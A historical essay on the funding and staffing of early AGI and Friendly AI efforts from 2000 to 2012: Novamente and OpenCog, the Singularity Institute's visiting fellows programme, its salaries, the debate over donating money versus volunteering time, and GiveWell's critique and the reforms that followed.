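In 2010, Goertzel wanted a paid staff of 33, including ten AI programmers, five programmers to make the software run efficiently on many machines, and separate teams for robots and virtual worlds. At about $130,000 each, including overheads, salaries would come to $4.3 million a year, and he rounded the total up to $5 million to cover equipment and an office. He thought five years of this would probably produce an AI with the abilities of a toddler. He wanted to pay close to market rates because many people with the right experience had families and homes, and he did not think recent graduates could do the job. Yudkowsky's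 $24,000 fellowship would have been too small to hire most of the people on Goertzel's list.

Rich people Goertzel had spoken to were interested but not confident of success. He thought he needed an impressive demonstration to convince them, but building one required their money.

### OpenCog

In 2002 Goertzel gave two reasons for keeping Novamente's code private. Business investors were nervous about open source, and managing outside contributors would take more time than the team had. Neither reason had to do with safety. He also said that "a sufficient infusion of dollars" could probably persuade him to make the project open source.

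Novamente did release part of its code six years later. *OpenCog*, a description of the new open-source project, credits the company with donating much of the initial code, adapted from its proprietary system. The Singularity Institute was a founding sponsor and supplied much of the money, while Novamente supplied staff. According to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, the Institute began funding one full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and one part-time developer, Joel Pitt, in January 2008. Goertzel also became the Institute's director of research, according to radical_negative_one's *Ben Goertzel*.

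The partnership was surprising because the Institute's 2004 policy was not to start any dangerous project before proving it would be safe, and Yudkowsky had written in January 2005 that if Novamente ever crossed the finish line, "we all die". He said he would otherwise have been working for Goertzel. Asked about this later, he said he and Goertzel each believed the other was mostly harmless. If he meant that Goertzel would not succeed, the Institute was taking little risk, but it is hard to see why donors should pay for the attempt.

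One answer is that the project was good for the Institute's reputation. Someone from the Institute later complained that people had refused to support an organisation that wrote no code, or whose main researcher had no degree. The Institute had then backed OpenCog and appointed Goertzel, who had a doctorate, but little changed. This was the closest thing to a test of Finney's 2002 advice about credentials, but it was a poor test because Goertzel disagreed with the Institute about safety.

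In the summer of 2008 Google paid eleven students to work on OpenCog and a related biology project through its Summer of Code, a programme that funds students to write open-source software. Goertzel reviewed the results in Google's post *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), and the copy on Open Hub has his byline as the Institute's research director. He was not a neutral judge, but he gave specific examples. Filip Maric replaced the core of a program that analyses English sentences and got the best analyses faster than before. Cesar Maracondes, working with Pitt, made good progress moving Novamente's system for reasoning about probabilities into the open code. Two of the other successes were tools for biologists.

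Goertzel found that the best projects were "summer sized chunks" that were useful by themselves. OpenCog's design made such projects possible because its separate programs for language, learning and reasoning read from and write to one shared store of knowledge, so a student can improve one program without understanding the rest. Michael Wilson had argued on SL4 that a general AI could not be divided like this. The students showed that people can divide the programming, but not that the finished parts would work together as a mind.

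Eleven students working for three months provide just under three person-years of work. Goertzel's plan for 33 people over five years called for 165. The students were also temporary, although Maric returned to his parser that autumn after a break, as it needed another couple of months.

It is harder to tell how much volunteers contributed to OpenCog. About 30 people came to a developers' meeting in California in October 2008, many probably drawn by the Institute's Singularity Summit, a public conference. Contributors' notes on Open Hub describe someone "tinkering" with a way to work out the senses of words, but it is unclear whether that person was paid. Goertzel was counting on paid staff for fast progress.

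Google funded another eight projects in 2009, under the listing *OpenCog sponsored by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence*. By then OpenCog could control virtual dogs that learned new behaviour by imitation and reward. In 2010 it still relied on a few full-time workers, graduate students at Xiamen University in China and whatever Novamente could spare from its contracts. By 2012 the partnership with the Institute had ended and an OpenCog Foundation had taken the Institute's place, according to Google's *OpenCog Foundation* (2012).

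### Whether to publish the code

When Goertzel described his plans in 2010, a reader of his blog asked whether "bad guys" might use a published design to build the AI first. An anonymous reader was glad Goertzel lacked the money, because nobody had solved the problem of Friendly AI. Once code is public, nobody can take it back or decide who runs it. The later justification for the Institute's private team was that it would avoid this danger.

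Goertzel conceded that people could misuse the technology, but thought that those with the skill to do so rarely want to cause mass destruction. He hoped that "good guys" would develop the technology first and build an "AGI Nanny" to stop others from making dangerous machines. The first reader answered that people with technical skill can also want power over others. Publishing the design also gives away some of the lead that the good guys need.

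Goertzel's more basic reply was that the Institute was wrong about the danger. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) reconstructed its argument that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve itself very fast, and would then probably have values that leave no room for humans. He thought the reasoning made sense but rejected the premises. He also doubted that anyone could solve Friendly AI by theory alone, without building systems and experimenting with them. He had still considered the AI's goals, and in *Novamente goal system* he had drafted a "MaximizeFriendliness" goal close to Yudkowsky's concept.

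One of his critics suggested building such systems to learn from them, but not running them until the theory was complete. A private team could agree to this, but an open project could not enforce it because anyone could download the code and run it.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AI. If so, a closed team cannot guarantee one either, and the choice between open and closed development depends on which gives better odds. Goertzel and Pitt proposed ways to improve the odds, such as building in the ability to learn ethics and teaching the AI in stages, much as one teaches a child. Hibbard, who had argued for regulation in 2003, also favoured open code because it lets many people search for errors and makes it harder for the designers to serve themselves at humanity's expense.

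Openness helps most if the main danger is an honest mistake in a version everybody uses. It protects much less against someone who changes a copy in private, where nobody can review the changes. How serious that danger is depends mainly on whether one copy could quickly become more powerful than all the others. Goertzel doubted that this could happen, but Yudkowsky did not.

### Investors, clients, donors and volunteers

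The companies, the Institute and OpenCog all mixed their sources of labour, but each source had its own effects.

| Source | Who controls the agenda | How long people stay | Who can inspect the work | What happens when the money stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | The founder, under pressure to sell a product | Mostly as long as there is cash | Usually only insiders | The company closes or finds something to sell |
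| Contracts | Clients, to a large extent | Years, for a core team | Clients see the product but not necessarily the design | The team loses its wages and its reason to build those parts |
| Donors | The researcher, if the donor shares the aim | As long as donors keep giving | Whoever the organisation chooses to show | The researcher uses up savings or takes another job |
| Volunteers | Each volunteer, within what the project accepts | Often a few months | Anyone, if the code is open | The code remains, but paid coordination ends |

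Donors gave Yudkowsky the most freedom to choose his own work, but there were hardly enough of them to pay one salary. Clients paid for a much larger team and took a good deal of control in return. Volunteers could choose what interested them, so a project could not count on them to do the dull or difficult parts.

Some staff keep working together after a company's funding ends. Webmind's AI team had shrunk from as many as 45 people to Novamente's eight within a year, but the core members had by then worked together for four years. They kept much of what they had learned, even though they started again with a new design. Open-source code preserves that knowledge much less well. Anyone could download OpenCog in 2010, but Goertzel wanted about half of any new team to have already worked on it or on Novamente, because otherwise too much time would go into "getting up to speed".

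## Visiting fellows, low salaries and the advice to give money, 2009 to 2012

In 2003 Yudkowsky had hoped to find programmers by writing a book on rationality. He wrote much of the material as online essays instead, and early in 2009 these became the core of LessWrong, a group blog about how to think more accurately. The Institute began recruiting there within months. LessWrong had a temporary ban on discussing AI, but *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* (2009) appeared as an exception because students would soon be free for the summer.

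The Institute had no particular vacancies and mainly wanted to see who was available. Any one strength was enough, such as brilliance at mathematics, a history of academic papers, experience running large events or reliability at dull tasks. The possible projects included forecasting progress in AI, writing papers on its risks and testing lessons in rationality. None of them involved building an AI, and the software skills on the list were explicitly for "non-AI" projects. But a paper on what goals an AI might develop was much closer to the Institute's research than the 2004 *I, Robot* website had been.

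### Room and board

Fifteen LessWrong readers spent the summer of 2009 working on such projects in a house in Santa Clara, California. Anna Salamon, who screened the applicants, invited more people that December in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (Salamon, 2009), and Thomas McCabe forwarded her call to SL4. In *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (Salamon, 2010), she described the fellows as volunteers who came for between a week and three months. The Institute covered their flights, rooms and food, but in the December call she had ruled out any "other stipend".

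A fellow was thus a supported volunteer, who received living costs but no wages. Like employees, fellows worked alongside the staff and cost the Institute money. Like volunteers, they could leave when they liked and often chose their own projects. Yudkowsky's rule in the Plan was to pay full-time contributors if the Institute could afford it. The fellows did not fit that rule well, although three months without wages is a much smaller sacrifice than three years.

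Free room and board in California did not cover the cost of being away from home. A student would lose the wages from a summer job, and an engineer would lose three months' salary while still having to pay a mortgage. One of the first fellows, a software developer from Sweden, avoided this problem by spending five weeks of his holiday at the house.

The Institute also had to persuade potential recruits that they were good enough to help. Salamon wrote that several brilliant people had never contacted it because they doubted their own ability, and that this timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it". "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", the page of requirements to which Emerson had sent applicants in 2004, was partly to blame. Yudkowsky explained that the page described only the team that would program the final AI and needed updating. One reader replied that it still gave the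 impression that the Institute had no use for anyone except programmers and donors. Yudkowsky answered that Salamon and her colleagues could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could.

### What the fellows produced

The Swedish developer gave the fullest account of a fellow's work, in a comment on Salamon's call. He worked on the Singularity Summit website, on papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton, and on The Uncertain Future, a site that calculates what a visitor's probability estimates about AI imply. Some of the summer's projects had been finished by the time he left. He came back that autumn and found a programming job in the Bay Area, partly so he could donate and partly to keep helping. Another member of the 2009 group returned as a volunteer to write mainly academic papers.

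These accounts come from people who liked the programme enough to recommend it under a recruitment notice. The outside assessments are not much more informative. *SIAI—An Examination*, a revision of the earlier analysis of the Institute's tax returns, judged 2009 more productive and cheaper than 2008. Its evidence of higher productivity was a larger Summit and the creation of the fellows programme, neither of which shows much about what the fellows achieved.

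Versions of many of the planned papers eventually appeared, but only after long delays. Shulman, one of the Institute's researchers, later admitted that the Institute had been far too optimistic about getting skilled people to make progress on the papers through the programme and by other means. A conference accepted one of them, on containing a superintelligence, but the conference never took place.

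Three months is a short time for a newcomer to learn a subject and write a publishable paper about it. Goertzel had found that his best student projects in 2008 were small enough to finish in a summer, and a web page fits that description better than a paper on AI goals.

The Institute had also tried to raise money for individual papers in a 2010 fundraising drive. According to Shulman, only two papers attracted specific donations, and most of the money went into general funds because few donors wanted to support a particular project. Finney and Smigrodzki had advised Yudkowsky in 2002 to offer funders a list of concrete goals. That may still have been good advice for foundations, but the Institute's individual donors seem to have given to the organisation as a whole.

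Readers also complained about the thin record of publications, although they mostly blamed Yudkowsky rather than the fellows. He replied that he was happy for other people at the Institute to publish papers, but that those working directly on Friendly AI should not spend time on appearances. Wei Dai, who had published a well-cited cryptographic design only on a mailing list and his homepage, pointed out that most potential donors were not experts in AI or decision theory and had little except status to judge by. If Dai was right, the Institute depended on its fellows and junior staff for part of the reputation that helped it raise money to pay Yudkowsky's salary.

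There is no known count of the fellows the Institute later hired, but the programme gave it a quick way to judge candidates. A few weeks in the same house would show fairly well how someone worked, whereas Anissimov had volunteered for more than three years before the Institute hired him full-time.

### Salaries in 2011

In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme, and others at the Institute. Karnofsky's notes include what most of them earned.

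| Person | Pay |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | $80,000 a year |
| Michael Vassar, president | $60,000 a year |
| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | About $50,000 a year |
| Anna Salamon | $36,000 a year |
| Jasen Murray, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk | Room and board plus $1,500 a month each |
| Other fellows | Room and board |

(The notes also contain a statement that every fellow received the $1,500. The sentence that limits it to three people looks like a correction by Murray or Willey, who both checked the text.)

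The four full-time salaries came to $226,000. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, so salaries and the programme together took up roughly $406,000 of a total budget of around $500,000. Stipends were only $4,500 of the monthly $15,000, and the rest presumably went on housing, food and travel. The money spent on the programme could have employed five more people at Salamon's salary. Five researchers working all year would probably have written more papers than a changing group of visitors, but they would have introduced fewer new people to the Institute.

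New contacts were apparently the main benefit. The Institute told Karnofsky that the programme was mostly a way to bring interesting people in for a few months, and that it had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". The Institute had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. If the fellows brought in nearly $180,000 of this, they accounted for between 40% and 72% of the money that did not come from Thiel. One or two well-paid programmers, or a single rich visitor, could have given much of this. The programme may also have cost less in its first year. But the notes do not name any donors attracted by the programme, and Murray was not a neutral judge.

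Yudkowsky's pay had more than tripled since his $24,000 fellowship of 2002. The Institute also told Karnofsky that it had no immediate plans for spending more money, except on a possible new project of Vassar's and better living and working space, though a full attempt to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. If its rough figures were right, the Institute was therefore no longer so poor that it had to ask people to work for room and board.

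Murray expected the fellows programme in its existing form to end that March and a summer "Rationality Bootcamp" to follow in June. The Institute continued to use people it did not fully support. It appointed research associates but, according to a reply under *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program*, could not pay them enough to work full-time. The arrangement was attractive because it brought the Institute some additional research for almost no additional money.

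### Money as the unit of caring

In the same spring that the Institute first asked LessWrong for volunteers, Yudkowsky told the site's readers that most volunteering is a poor way to help. His essay *Money: The Unit of Caring* (Yudkowsky, 2009) starts from an idea he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A rational agent should divide its resources, such as time, so that an extra unit would do as much good on one task as on another. To compare tasks this way, the agent needs a common measure of value, and Yudkowsky argued that society's measure is money.

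His main example is a lawyer who spends an hour serving at a soup kitchen, when he could have worked an extra hour at the office and given the kitchen enough to hire somebody for five hours. Suppose he earns $100 an hour and the kitchen pays $20. If the gift is fully deductible from his taxable income, an hour of legal work pays for five hours of serving soup. If he gets no deduction and keeps only $65 after tax, it pays for three and a quarter hours.

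The lawyer may be better at serving soup than the person the kitchen would hire. If he works twice as fast, his hour there is worth two of the helper's hours, still far fewer than the five he could fund with an hour's pay. Economists call this comparative advantage, and *Things I Wish They'd Taught Me When I Was Younger* applies it to a lawyer who is an excellent house cleaner but should still pay someone else to clean. It also connects the argument to "earning to give", the effective altruist practice of taking a well-paid job in order to donate. *Donate Money, Not Time or Stuff* quotes Yudkowsky's example and extends the advice to donated goods, which are often the wrong goods or in the wrong place.

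Yudkowsky allowed some exceptions. People who cannot find enough paid work may do better to give the time they would otherwise sell. A lawyer can also reasonably volunteer as a lawyer if the charity needs one and he makes the work a priority, giving it a large, uninterrupted block of time rather than repeatedly postponing an hour's work and finally doing it in spare minutes over three weeks.

This makes the essay consistent with the fellows programme, at least in principle. A mathematician who spent two months at the house working on decision theory was giving a large block of time in her specialty. But the Institute also expected its fellows to help at the 2010 Summit, where a mathematician checking tickets would be working outside her specialty, much like the lawyer serving soup.

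In the essay, Yudkowsky also returned to a complaint from the Plan, where in 2000 he had made fun of the tobacco executive who atones by working as a charity's clerk. Now he attacked the belief that a person who gives "mere money" does not care enough to get involved. He saw the gift as representing every hour the donor worked to earn it.

### The readers' objections

Several readers thought Yudkowsky had overlooked how volunteering affects volunteers. One warned that it is easy to send a cheque and forget about it, while an afternoon with other supporters builds lasting loyalty, so charities that only ask for money would suffer from "care decay". Another said from experience that charities accept volunteers because people who have given time tend to give more money later.

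Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. He did not object if the lawyer needed an hour at the soup kitchen to remind himself why he was doing all this, as long as he also donated some of his earnings. In a later essay, he advised people to get their good feelings from one activity and do their most effective giving through another, because a single activity chosen for both purposes would serve neither very well.

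That is good advice for a donor who is already committed, but the care-decay objection was about how people become committed. The Institute's experience supports the objection. The Swedish developer went from reading essays to living at the house, and then took a job partly to donate. If the programme did almost pay for itself, it did so by turning volunteers into donors.

Other readers objected that many people cannot sell an extra hour. A salaried employee may earn nothing for staying late, and the employer may forbid a second job. One reader valued his leisure at only a dollar an hour, so he reckoned that giving a charity 100 hours of it would be the same sacrifice as giving $100. At the kitchen's $20 an hour, $100 would hire help for only five hours, so he could give the kitchen 20 times as much labour by volunteering.

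The objection is sound, and Yudkowsky's exception for people without enough paid work arguably covers it, though he probably did not mean to include salaried professionals. But the objection applies only to the next spare hour. The same employee is paid for forty other hours a week and can donate part of that salary regardless of how he spends his evenings.

Trust was another difficulty, because a dishonest charity can send donors the same appeals as an honest one. One reader suggested that a charity might accept volunteers, even inefficient ones, to show that it has nothing to hide. When someone else argued that people prefer to give work because they want to know that a cause is sincere, Yudkowsky told doubters to find an organisation they trusted enough to support with money, such as the Foresight Institute. He did not say how a stranger might come to trust an organisation, but somebody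 who had lived with the Singularity Institute's staff for a month was in a good position to decide whether to trust it.

A volunteer for Wikipedia's parent foundation thought the advice to give money did not fit his organisation. It has very few staff and hundreds of thousands of volunteers, and it would rather have a rich person's knowledge than their money. Experts can contribute to Wikipedia five minutes at a time because they can correct one article without understanding the others. The Institute had little research that people could divide up like that.

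### The job at $3,000 a month

In January 2012 Yudkowsky advertised on LessWrong for one or two full-time employees to design lessons in rationality. Most of the work was inventing exercises on topics such as the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing something only because one has already spent money or effort on it. The Institute would also consider hourly contractors and volunteers. The salary was the Institute's standard $3,000 a month, the same as Salamon had earned a year earlier, and Yudkowsky said it could rise considerably if the project succeeded.

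One reader replied that at this salary the Institute was "practically looking for volunteers". Another estimated that people with the skills in the advertisement could earn three to four times as much in the Bay Area, and two to three times as much in Austin, Texas. He suspected that the Institute wanted true believers who would accept a sacrifice, or hoped to profit from young idealists who did not know how much they could earn. He thought the advertisement should have said so in either case. Someone pointed out that $3,000 was also a reasonable monthly rent for a three-room flat in the area.

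The complaint surprised readers elsewhere. One calculated that the salary was 150% of the average American income, at a time of 9% unemployment, for creative work that might improve the world. Another had never earned more than about $2,500 a month, working 55 hours a week at $12 an hour. Several found it off-putting that people on LessWrong took incomes near six figures for granted.

Much of this disagreement was about what the job required. Under the heading "Skills needed", Yudkowsky had listed skills from professional writing to technical drawing and asked for people with at least one, but critics priced the job as if one person had to have them all. A salary of $36,000 could be fair for a cartoonist who is good at preparing slides but a third of the market rate for an experienced software engineer.

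Salamon said that the project needed help immediately and lacked the budget to pay more. She denied that the salary was a "sneaky attempt to obtain only dedicated idealists". She expected it to suit people who had few expenses, wanted to learn, or were willing to bet that the project could later pay market wages. Someone else at the Institute said that a recent advertisement for a different job at a similar salary had attracted applicants with doctorates and three years' experience.

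The budget explanation seems slightly inconsistent with what the Institute had told Karnofsky eleven months earlier, that it had no immediate plans for more money. But the lessons were a new project, and an organisation can lack money for a new project while comfortably covering its existing costs.

One reader proposed posting tasks of less than an hour on LessWrong for people who would never apply for a job. When the Institute answered that it wanted full-time employees, he replied that it might be trying to fill the wrong position. He recommended a part-time volunteer coordinator, citing a botanical garden in Vancouver where one staff member organised unpaid gardeners, some of whom did work worth perhaps $50 an hour. He conceded that gardening is easier to divide up than the Institute's work. The Institute had appointed its own volunteer coordinator ten years earlier.

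The job had benefits besides money. In *Teaching rationality made me better (at research and other things)*, someone who had helped to teach at the Institute's 2011 rationality camp recommended the work and reported that it had made them much more motivated and productive. The first commenter asked for numbers. An employer can fairly count such benefits as part of the pay if they are real, but applicants have to trust that they are.

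### Commitment and skill

Low pay is an uneven way to screen out people who only want the money, because the same salary requires very different sacrifices from different people. At $36,000 a year, a writer who could earn $40,000 elsewhere gives up $4,000, while a software engineer who could earn $108,000 gives up $72,000. The engineer therefore has to be far more committed than the writer to accept the same job. Low pay hardly tests the commitment of people with few other options, and it turns away skilled people who care a good deal about the cause but not enough to give up $72,000 a year.

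The applicants in 2012 fit this account fairly well. Those with doctorates may have applied because they lacked academic jobs rather than because they were devoted to the Institute. A medical graduate who defended the salary said he might apply if he failed to get a hospital post, because American hospitals take on new doctors only in July and he would otherwise have a year to fill. He was plainly sympathetic, but the salary attracted him mainly because his alternative for that year might have been poor.

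The critic who had called the salary too low advised him to become a doctor anyway and send the Institute everything he earned above $36,000. Yudkowsky had made this argument himself in 2009, and the critic was now using it against his advertisement. Ignoring tax, the engineer in the example could likewise live on $36,000 and donate $72,000, enough to employ two other people at the Institute's standard salary. He should take the job himself only if he would be more useful than the two of them combined.

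That calculation assumes that the Institute can find two suitable people to hire. It probably could for lesson design, but Yudkowsky doubted that it could for research on Friendly AI. Replying to Salamon's call in 2009, he had said that he was looking for people at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, that the professional skills he needed did not yet exist, and that it was practically impossible to advertise for them. If so, a donation could not replace the right researcher, and losing that researcher to save $72,000 would be a mistake.

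The Institute did not need low pay to test candidates' commitment, because it planned to give each of them hourly work or a trial month before offering a full-time job. A month of work shows both skill and commitment, and would have shown them just as well at a higher salary. Yudkowsky had argued in the Plan that sacrifice uses up willpower and is unnecessary to prove altruism, so by his reasoning a trial at full pay was the better test.

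## The reforms of 2011 to 2013 and the organisations that followed

By early 2011 the Institute was paying four people full-time salaries, but it had not convinced the charity evaluators. GiveWell (2010) had published Karnofsky's opinion that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. The Institute also still lacked a working donor database and good bookkeeping, and it had no strategic plan until August 2011.

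### An unpaid visitor becomes director

Luke Muehlhauser did much of the work on that plan as an unpaid visiting fellow. He came to the Bay Area in April 2011, and one of his first projects was to spend over a hundred hours writing the plan with everyone at the Institute. The Institute hired him as a researcher in September and made him executive director in November. In December he answered LessWrong readers' questions in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. He recalled that he had not thought himself special enough to apply even for an unpaid place until Louie Helm, a volunteer who later became the Institute's director of development, talked him into it over Skype.

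A reader called quartz asked what he would do about the Institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". Quartz claimed that essentially no academics thought the Institute did high-quality research, and that this would make it hard to find recruits through professors. Carl Shulman replied that the well-known philosopher David Chalmers considered the Institute's work on decision theory, the study of rational choice, a major advance. But Chalmers was frustrated that the Institute had done so little to tell other philosophers about it. Shulman admitted that such supporters were a minority and that nobody on the staff had a doctorate.

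In March 2011 Muehlhauser argued that the Institute should publish in academic journals, partly because some donors would then take it more seriously. He changed his mind after he arrived, and came to prefer blog posts and working papers. Journals took between four months and two years to publish a paper, and authors often did most of their work after a journal had accepted it, adjusting sentences rather than improving ideas. Muehlhauser estimated that 30 to 40 papers needed only to be written up.

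Muehlhauser's example of fast research was the Polymath Project, in which the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help solve a difficult problem on his blog. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments and solved a harder problem than the one Gowers had set. Muehlhauser thought LessWrong readers had done something similar, though more slowly, with decision theory.

Polymath is a better argument for unpaid research than anything in the Institute's own history. But Gowers and Terence Tao, another participant, both had university salaries and were volunteers only in that nobody paid them extra. They also started with a precise problem. When a reader asked what the Institute would have someone as able as Tao do if he offered to work full-time on Friendly AI for free, Muehlhauser listed several open questions, such as how an agent should make decisions when it can edit the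 code that makes them. Even a volunteer of that ability would have needed someone to prepare the work, because Muehlhauser said the Institute still had to explain these problems in technical detail and did not have enough researchers or money to do so.

### How many researchers the outreach had produced

Wei Dai wrote that after several years of Yudkowsky's essays, the Institute apparently did not have "even a single full-time FAI [Friendly AI] researcher", and asked whether it had expected this result.

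Shulman said that growing numbers of talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing interest, and that some were taking doctorates in AI, but there was hardly a core team for them to join. Yudkowsky had been busy with the essays and a book, and planned to return to AI full-time afterwards. Shulman was confident that, with plenty of money, the Institute could assemble a fairly competent team from people he already knew. He was less sure that it could assemble one good enough to matter on the scale of the whole field, noting that the Manhattan Project had 21 past or future Nobel laureates.

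The outreach may therefore have worked better than Dai's count suggests, since it found people the Institute was not ready to employ. But the Institute had justified years of essays as a way to recruit researchers, and it had not built the team those researchers were supposed to join.

Dai also worried that, if the recruiting succeeded, a team able to build an AI might build an unfriendly one by mistake. He was not convinced that even world-class researchers would do more good than harm. Shulman thought that talent mattered less here than good judgement, character and a willingness to abandon a design that nobody could show to be safe. Dai answered that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that are wrong or prove the wrong thing.

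He asked the Institute to publish more of its strategic reasoning so that outsiders could find mistakes. Muehlhauser agreed in principle but expected to learn more from one hour with the researcher Paul Christiano and one with Nick Bostrom than from four hours writing up a question for casual readers. Even free advice takes staff time, because somebody has to explain the problem and read the answers. Dai pointed out that the decision theory discussions had another benefit, since some of the readers who took part had become the Institute's research associates.

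### Karnofsky's critique

On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. Much of the post was about the Institute's theory. He thought programmers could build a powerful AI as a tool that, like Google Maps, displays the best options and leaves people to act on them. He also thought the Institute made things more dangerous by assuming an AI that acts on its own. Yudkowsky replied that such tools have hidden dangers too, and that making either kind of AI safe requires the experts the Institute was trying to recruit.

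Karnofsky then assessed the Institute's staff. A charity that distributes mosquito nets is repeating something that has worked before, so donors can look at past results. The Institute was attempting something new, so he thought donors had to give a lot of weight to its staff's general competence. He doubted that competence for several reasons. He had read a great deal of the Institute's writing without finding a clear answer to his main objections. Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported the Institute, but Karnofsky had seen no statement from either endorsing its particular views. The staff published little for a group of their size and seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on AI.

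He also thought the Institute avoided tests it might fail, such as trying to develop a harmless product that people would pay for or to win over impressive outsiders. Its supporters often seemed to believe that they were more rational than other people. He saw no good evidence for this, and expected the belief to make them too selective about whom they hired and whose criticism they took seriously. In 2004, the Institute had wanted only Singularitarians on its core team. Staff who share their employer's beliefs may accept lower pay, but they are also less likely to notice errors in those beliefs.

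The most embarrassing item was a theft of $118,803, which Karnofsky compared with a 2009 budget of $541,080. (Muehlhauser once gave the year as 2010.) The stolen money was about 22% of that budget, or more than three years' pay at the Institute's standard salary. Karnofsky called the theft a major failure of hiring or of internal controls.

He thought that withholding money would do more for the Institute's mission than donating, because it would give the Institute a reason to improve. Donors who cared about risks to humanity could put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation. Muehlhauser objected that improvements cost money, and that it would be easier to reform the Institute than to reassemble its supporters and staff elsewhere.

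### Whether more money was the answer

Muehlhauser agreed with many of the complaints about past competence. He listed changes he and his colleagues had made since September 2011, including a donor database, monthly progress reports, records of what large projects cost and regular meetings with each staff member. Three or four people now checked the bank accounts. He called these changes basic organisation rather than a triumph.

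Yudkowsky commented that none of this would have been possible with the funding of earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, arguing that many of the changes had cost very little. He had written a list of the Institute's open research problems in 16 hours. When he telephoned the Institute's advisers as the new director, most of them said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He wrote that much of what the Institute had lacked was in *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that "Money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things".

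Yudkowsky then clarified in the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not managed to either. Donations had kept it going long enough to find Muehlhauser and to take the risk of paying him before anyone knew he would become director. This fits with Muehlhauser's account, because the donations had not made anyone there good at running the Institute.

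Other readers thought the Institute was fairly typical. One had seen Wikipedia's parent foundation and a music industry association take years to change from groups of enthusiasts into organisations with professional staff, and said that everyone felt stupid afterwards. Another guessed that most badly run charities close because they never find a donor like Peter Thiel. A generous donor gives a charity time to learn how to run itself, but also allows it to delay doing so.

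The fellows programme had not helped much with management, and the Institute found its best manager partly by luck. One person involved remembered a points system that rewarded fellows for conference papers, popular LessWrong posts, cleaning the house and giving lifts, but not for improving the organisation. When this person offered to help run the Institute, someone told them they were "too competent" and should start another business instead. Another commenter insisted that finding new managers had been part of the programme's purpose, but if so, the points system did not reflect it.

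### Bookkeepers and volunteers

After the theft, readers asked whether an independent accountant audited the books. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, one reader said that a friend studying accounting would never donate to an organisation without an audit. The Institute replied that an outside accountant prepared its tax returns, but that before an audit it had to hire a bookkeeper to get the accounts into a state an auditor would approve. It had interviewed one candidate and was arranging to interview two more. It also offered to reserve donations for this purpose if donors asked.

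Readers suggested getting the audit for free. Deloitte, one of the largest accounting firms, did free work for charities, but only if someone at the firm applied on the charity's behalf and the charity already had a connection with the firm, such as a Deloitte employee on its board. A reader with contacts there offered to look into it. Muehlhauser said free accounting was at about number 27 on his list of urgent tasks. Skilled volunteer work can save a lot of money, but somebody at the Institute would have had to spend time building the relationship first.

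Muehlhauser had similar trouble with ordinary volunteers. He cited GiveWell's experience that almost 80% of the people who wrote in asking for unpaid work never completed one assignment. At the Institute, he said, far fewer than 20% were useful, though he had six to eight volunteers who were fairly productive. When a reader offered to give a substantial part of his time, Muehlhauser told him that he could tell almost nothing from an excited e-mail about whether a person would help. The reader replied that he had already written to the Institute several times without an answer, and asked for a task to prove himself.

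Both had a point. Suppose one applicant in ten is useful, and it takes an hour to answer each one and set a first task. The Institute then spends ten hours finding a good volunteer, which is worthwhile if he stays for a few months but not if he leaves after correcting one page. Spending less time on each applicant makes the search more likely to be worthwhile. In 2012 the Institute launched SingularityVolunteers.org, a website with game-like features where people could show what they could do on small tasks.

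Muehlhauser relied more on remote researchers, whom the Institute paid for particular pieces of work. He had a dozen papers in progress and planned to do 5% to 20% of the hours on each himself, directing the research and writing the final draft. He also hired a philosopher, Rachael Briggs, to explain Yudkowsky's decision theory for a leading philosophy journal. In 2004 Jeff Medina and others had argued on SL4 about whether Yudkowsky could publish in such journals without a degree. Paying someone who already wrote for them was simpler and did not take up several years of Yudkowsky's time.

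### The wiki

In May 2012 Muehlhauser proposed an online encyclopedia of AI risk, showing readers how the main arguments depended on one another. According to *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, the articles would be free to read and about as difficult as those in *Scientific American*. The model was Scholarpedia, an encyclopedia written by experts. Only selected people could create or change an article. The Institute's researchers would be the first editors, and most of the authors would be its staff, research associates and remote researchers.

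The would-be volunteer had made his offer in the discussion of this plan. Another reader thought paying people to edit the wiki was a good way to stop it from decaying, and Muehlhauser replied that he had "no hope of doing this entirely with volunteers". Wikipedia manages with volunteers because it has so many readers that a few of them will correct almost any mistake. A specialist wiki might have only a few dozen readers able to spot a mistake in an article on decision theory, so someone has to be responsible for the articles that nobody feels like improving.

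Volunteers could still have done part of the work. A newcomer can correct punctuation, check references or report an unclear paragraph, and a paid editor can approve the changes quickly. Checking whether an article states an argument correctly takes far longer, so the editor may save little time by having a volunteer write it. This division of labour is close to the one in Yudkowsky's Plan.

Dai suggested improving LessWrong's wiki instead, which readers already used. The Institute did this first. *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* reported that the Institute had created or greatly expanded a long list of articles to prepare for the more ambitious scholarly wiki. The project's manager had put content ahead of presentation, so some of the grammar and style still needed attention, which would have suited volunteers well. The separate scholarly wiki does not seem to have followed.

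### The sale of the Summit and a new name

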